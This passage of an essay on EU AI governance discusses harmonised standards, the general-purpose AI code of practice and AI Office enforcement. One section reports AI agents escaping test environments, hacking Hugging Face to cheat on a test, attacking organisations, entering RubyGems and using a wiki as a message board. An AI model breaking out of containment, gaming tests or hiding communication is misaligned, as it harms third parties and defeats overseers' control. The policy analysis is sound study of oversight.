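The Commission disputed the charge that companies dominated the committee, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But this figure combines groups with very different interests, and an "independent" expert may be working for a company, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount is also little guide to who has the time to write drafts and attend meetings. The Commission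 holds no data on the experts' employers.

Civil society is represented in the committee's work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but these grants must cover their standardisation work in every field. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for such groups.

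The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning experts who have a conflict of interest, but not to publishing who employs them.

### How voluntary the standards are

Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, and the European Commission describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity. In January 2025, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" (European Commission, 2025). A year later, pressed by the Ombudsman, it acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting of standards.

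The EU's Court of Justice had already held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law if the Commission has requested, monitored and cited it, even if a private body wrote it. A builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that swelled beneath a Dublin youth centre and damaged it. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court ruled that it could because the standard was part of EU law. The standard had legal effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance by other means.

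In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel testing. The Commission had refused in order to protect commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The standards are formally optional for AI providers, but the alternative is expensive. A company that does not follow them must work out what "sufficiently representative" means and persuade an authority that its interpretation is correct. Large companies can afford the lawyers and engineers for this, but start-ups will usually follow the standards.

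The rulings give the public access to finished standards but not to the process of writing them. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had left this question open. The inquiry led to a request for more transparency, which the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November, after much of the drafting was over.

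### Co-regulation or regulated self-regulation?

Under Hoffmann-Riem's definitions, harmonised standards are clearly hybrid regulation, or co-regulation, because a public authority, the Commission, requests them and decides whether they carry legal weight. They also fit his broader idea of regulated self-regulation, since private experts draft them with some autonomy under a law that ties their work to public purposes. Co-regulation is the more accurate label because of the Commission's role and because trade unions and consumer groups help draft the standards alongside the industry that has to follow them. The scheme comes closest to self-regulation later, when the maker of a CV tool assesses its own product.

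Whether a technical standard counts as societal self-regulation or co-regulation depends on whether the Commission cites it. ISO/IEC 42001 is societal self-regulation because companies around the world use it without any state telling them to. The same text would have become co-regulation if CEN and CENELEC had adopted it for the AI Act and the Commission had cited it.

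## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The method that the AI Act applies to a CV-screening tool does not suit general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because these models have too many possible uses. The Act gives their providers separate duties and lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, at least until a harmonised standard exists.

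### The duties and the code's legal effect

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must also test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and secure the models against attack. The duties under both articles began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

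Under Article 56, the AI Office arranges a code that sets out these duties in detail. The idea came late in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed untested legal rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The final Act keeps some of this contradiction between compulsion and self-regulation, because signing is voluntary but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

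Signatories gain less than companies that follow a harmonised standard, because the code creates no presumption of conformity. They can still use the code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. The Commission can also count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

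As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the EU AI Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, as it still can with data protection codes. It was never clear what this would mean for a company that had not signed. The 2026 amendments removed the power. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers the legal duties and publishes its assessment. It may still write "common rules", but only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. While that judgement stands, the Commission can't impose the code or a substitute on a company that refuses to sign, although Articles 53 and 55 bind that company anyway.

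### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Model providers, civil society groups, academics and companies that build on the models commented on three drafts, and the providers also had separate workshops. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

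The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit, among other things, to follow the Robots Exclusion Protocol when they collect training data. A convention that began as societal self-regulation thus helps companies show that they comply with EU law. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

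Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Article 56 provides only for the opposite choice, allowing providers of less capable models to leave out that chapter, but the Commission accepted xAI's partial signature.

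### What the company decides for itself

Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory writes its own "framework" for judging and limiting systemic risks. The signatory must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of finalising it.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at programming. Among other risks, it must assess whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. In its framework, the company divides this risk into levels. It might set one level for a model that can exploit publicly known software flaws and a higher one for a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. It then tests the model, compares the results with these levels, allows a margin for error and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the company can release the model and send the AI Office a report with its results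 and reasons. If not, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

| Question | What the chapter fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Four that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Whether its model poses others |
| How dangerous is too dangerous? | Levels must be measurable | Where each level lies |
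| Who tests the model? | Outside evaluators as well as staff, with exceptions | Which evaluators to hire |
| Which safeguards are needed? | They must be appropriate to the risk | Which ones to use |
| May the model go on sale? | Only if the risk is acceptable | Whether it is acceptable |

The AI Office can object to a framework, but providers do not need its approval to release a model. Two companies can therefore sign the same code and set different limits for the same danger. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

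In some respects the code requires more of companies than the Act does. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses. Signatories to the code must consider them when identifying risks, and reassess their framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

### Did large companies weaken the code?

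In April 2025 the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which also complained about the standards committee, alleged that model providers had privileged access to the drafting of the code. They objected in particular to the separate workshops.

The successive drafts lend the charge some support. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In the final version it is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and it is covered only by a general duty to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final version also dropped the performance indicators that were in the second draft. It is not clear from the drafts who brought about either change, and the first has a defensible reason, since discrimination often depends on how a particular employer or bank uses a model. The companies also did not get everything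 they wanted. The final version kept the requirement for outside testing, and Meta found the code too strict to sign.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry more that the discretion remaining after the drafting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. But they also find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject that gets relatively little attention in the Act itself.

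The argument for giving developers a large role is that they know the most. They have the models and the unpublished test results, and there is no settled method for measuring how close a model is to escaping human control. If parliament had fixed a threshold in 2024, it might be useless by now. That is a good reason to consult developers, but outside experts wrote this code, so developers aren't the only ones who can write the rules. Technical knowledge can help a company estimate how much its model would assist an attacker, but it can't settle how much of that danger the public should have to accept. The code leaves that second judgement largely to the company, and I know of no technical reason why it should.

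### The backstop since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, if necessary with outside experts. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined merely for refusing to supply information.

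Article 93 also allows a settlement. A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could produce safeguards faster than a long dispute would, but it is also the type of bargain that Hoffmann-Riem warned about.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August. The requests concerned protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very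 cooperative and the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to be ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Office's resources are modest. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the necessary legal powers but needs more money, expertise and political support.

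### Agents that left their test environments

Incidents inside the companies were the first serious test of the code. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in other companies' software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and in September Google reported a similar case involving three companies.

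Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the hack, so the complaint is fair only if the notice came after the post.

A more troubling incident occurred earlier, in May, when OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a public software registry. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new accounts for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI maintained that its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé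 un incident de sécurité*. In a third case, agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported it, but Euractiv writes that the company did not file a report.

Part of the problem is the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A break-in may involve none of these. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The code is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the company first judges what is serious, and if it decides not to report a breach, the AI Office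 may not find out.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission asked leading providers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

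By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had announced no fine or order against either. The July hack happened before the Commission could impose fines, so a penalty would probably have to be based on failings that continued after 2 August.

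### Does the Act reach models in testing?

The companies may have a stronger defence in the Act's exemption for research and testing before release, since these incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to such work and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

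The Commission took a broader view, telling Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. That word would add little if the exemption covered everything before release. But the exemption is just as explicit, and it contains no exception for tests that go wrong. The Commission's case is strongest for a model that the company later sells in the EU and weakest for one that it keeps for internal use. Hoffmann-Riem noticed that the 2021 draft lacked special rules for risky research, and until a court decides, that gap remains at least partly open.

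The code could narrow this gap, because its signatories accept safety commitments that apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep these commitments. He was less confident about removing a model from the market, since a provider can shut down one model and continue with another. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so where the exemption applies, breaking a commitment under the code may have no legal consequence.

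### Where the code fits in Hoffmann-Riem's typology

The code is co-regulation. The AI Office organised the drafting, experts chosen by the Commission wrote the text, and the Commission decides what weight it carries. Companies had less control over its wording than they have over that of harmonised standards, which their employees can help draft.

The frameworks that companies write under the code are closer to regulated self-regulation. Each company has considerable autonomy in making its own rules, and Article 55 ties those rules to public safety. The frameworks also resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the regulator does not have to approve a company's rules before they take effect.

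The AI Office formally has more discretion than the KJM has in German youth protection, because it can reject a company's assessment simply for being wrong. But errors are harder for the AI Office to find than for the KJM, which can watch the same film as the private examiners. The AI Office has to obtain access to a model, repeat or replace the company's tests, and interpret the results with a few dozen specialists.
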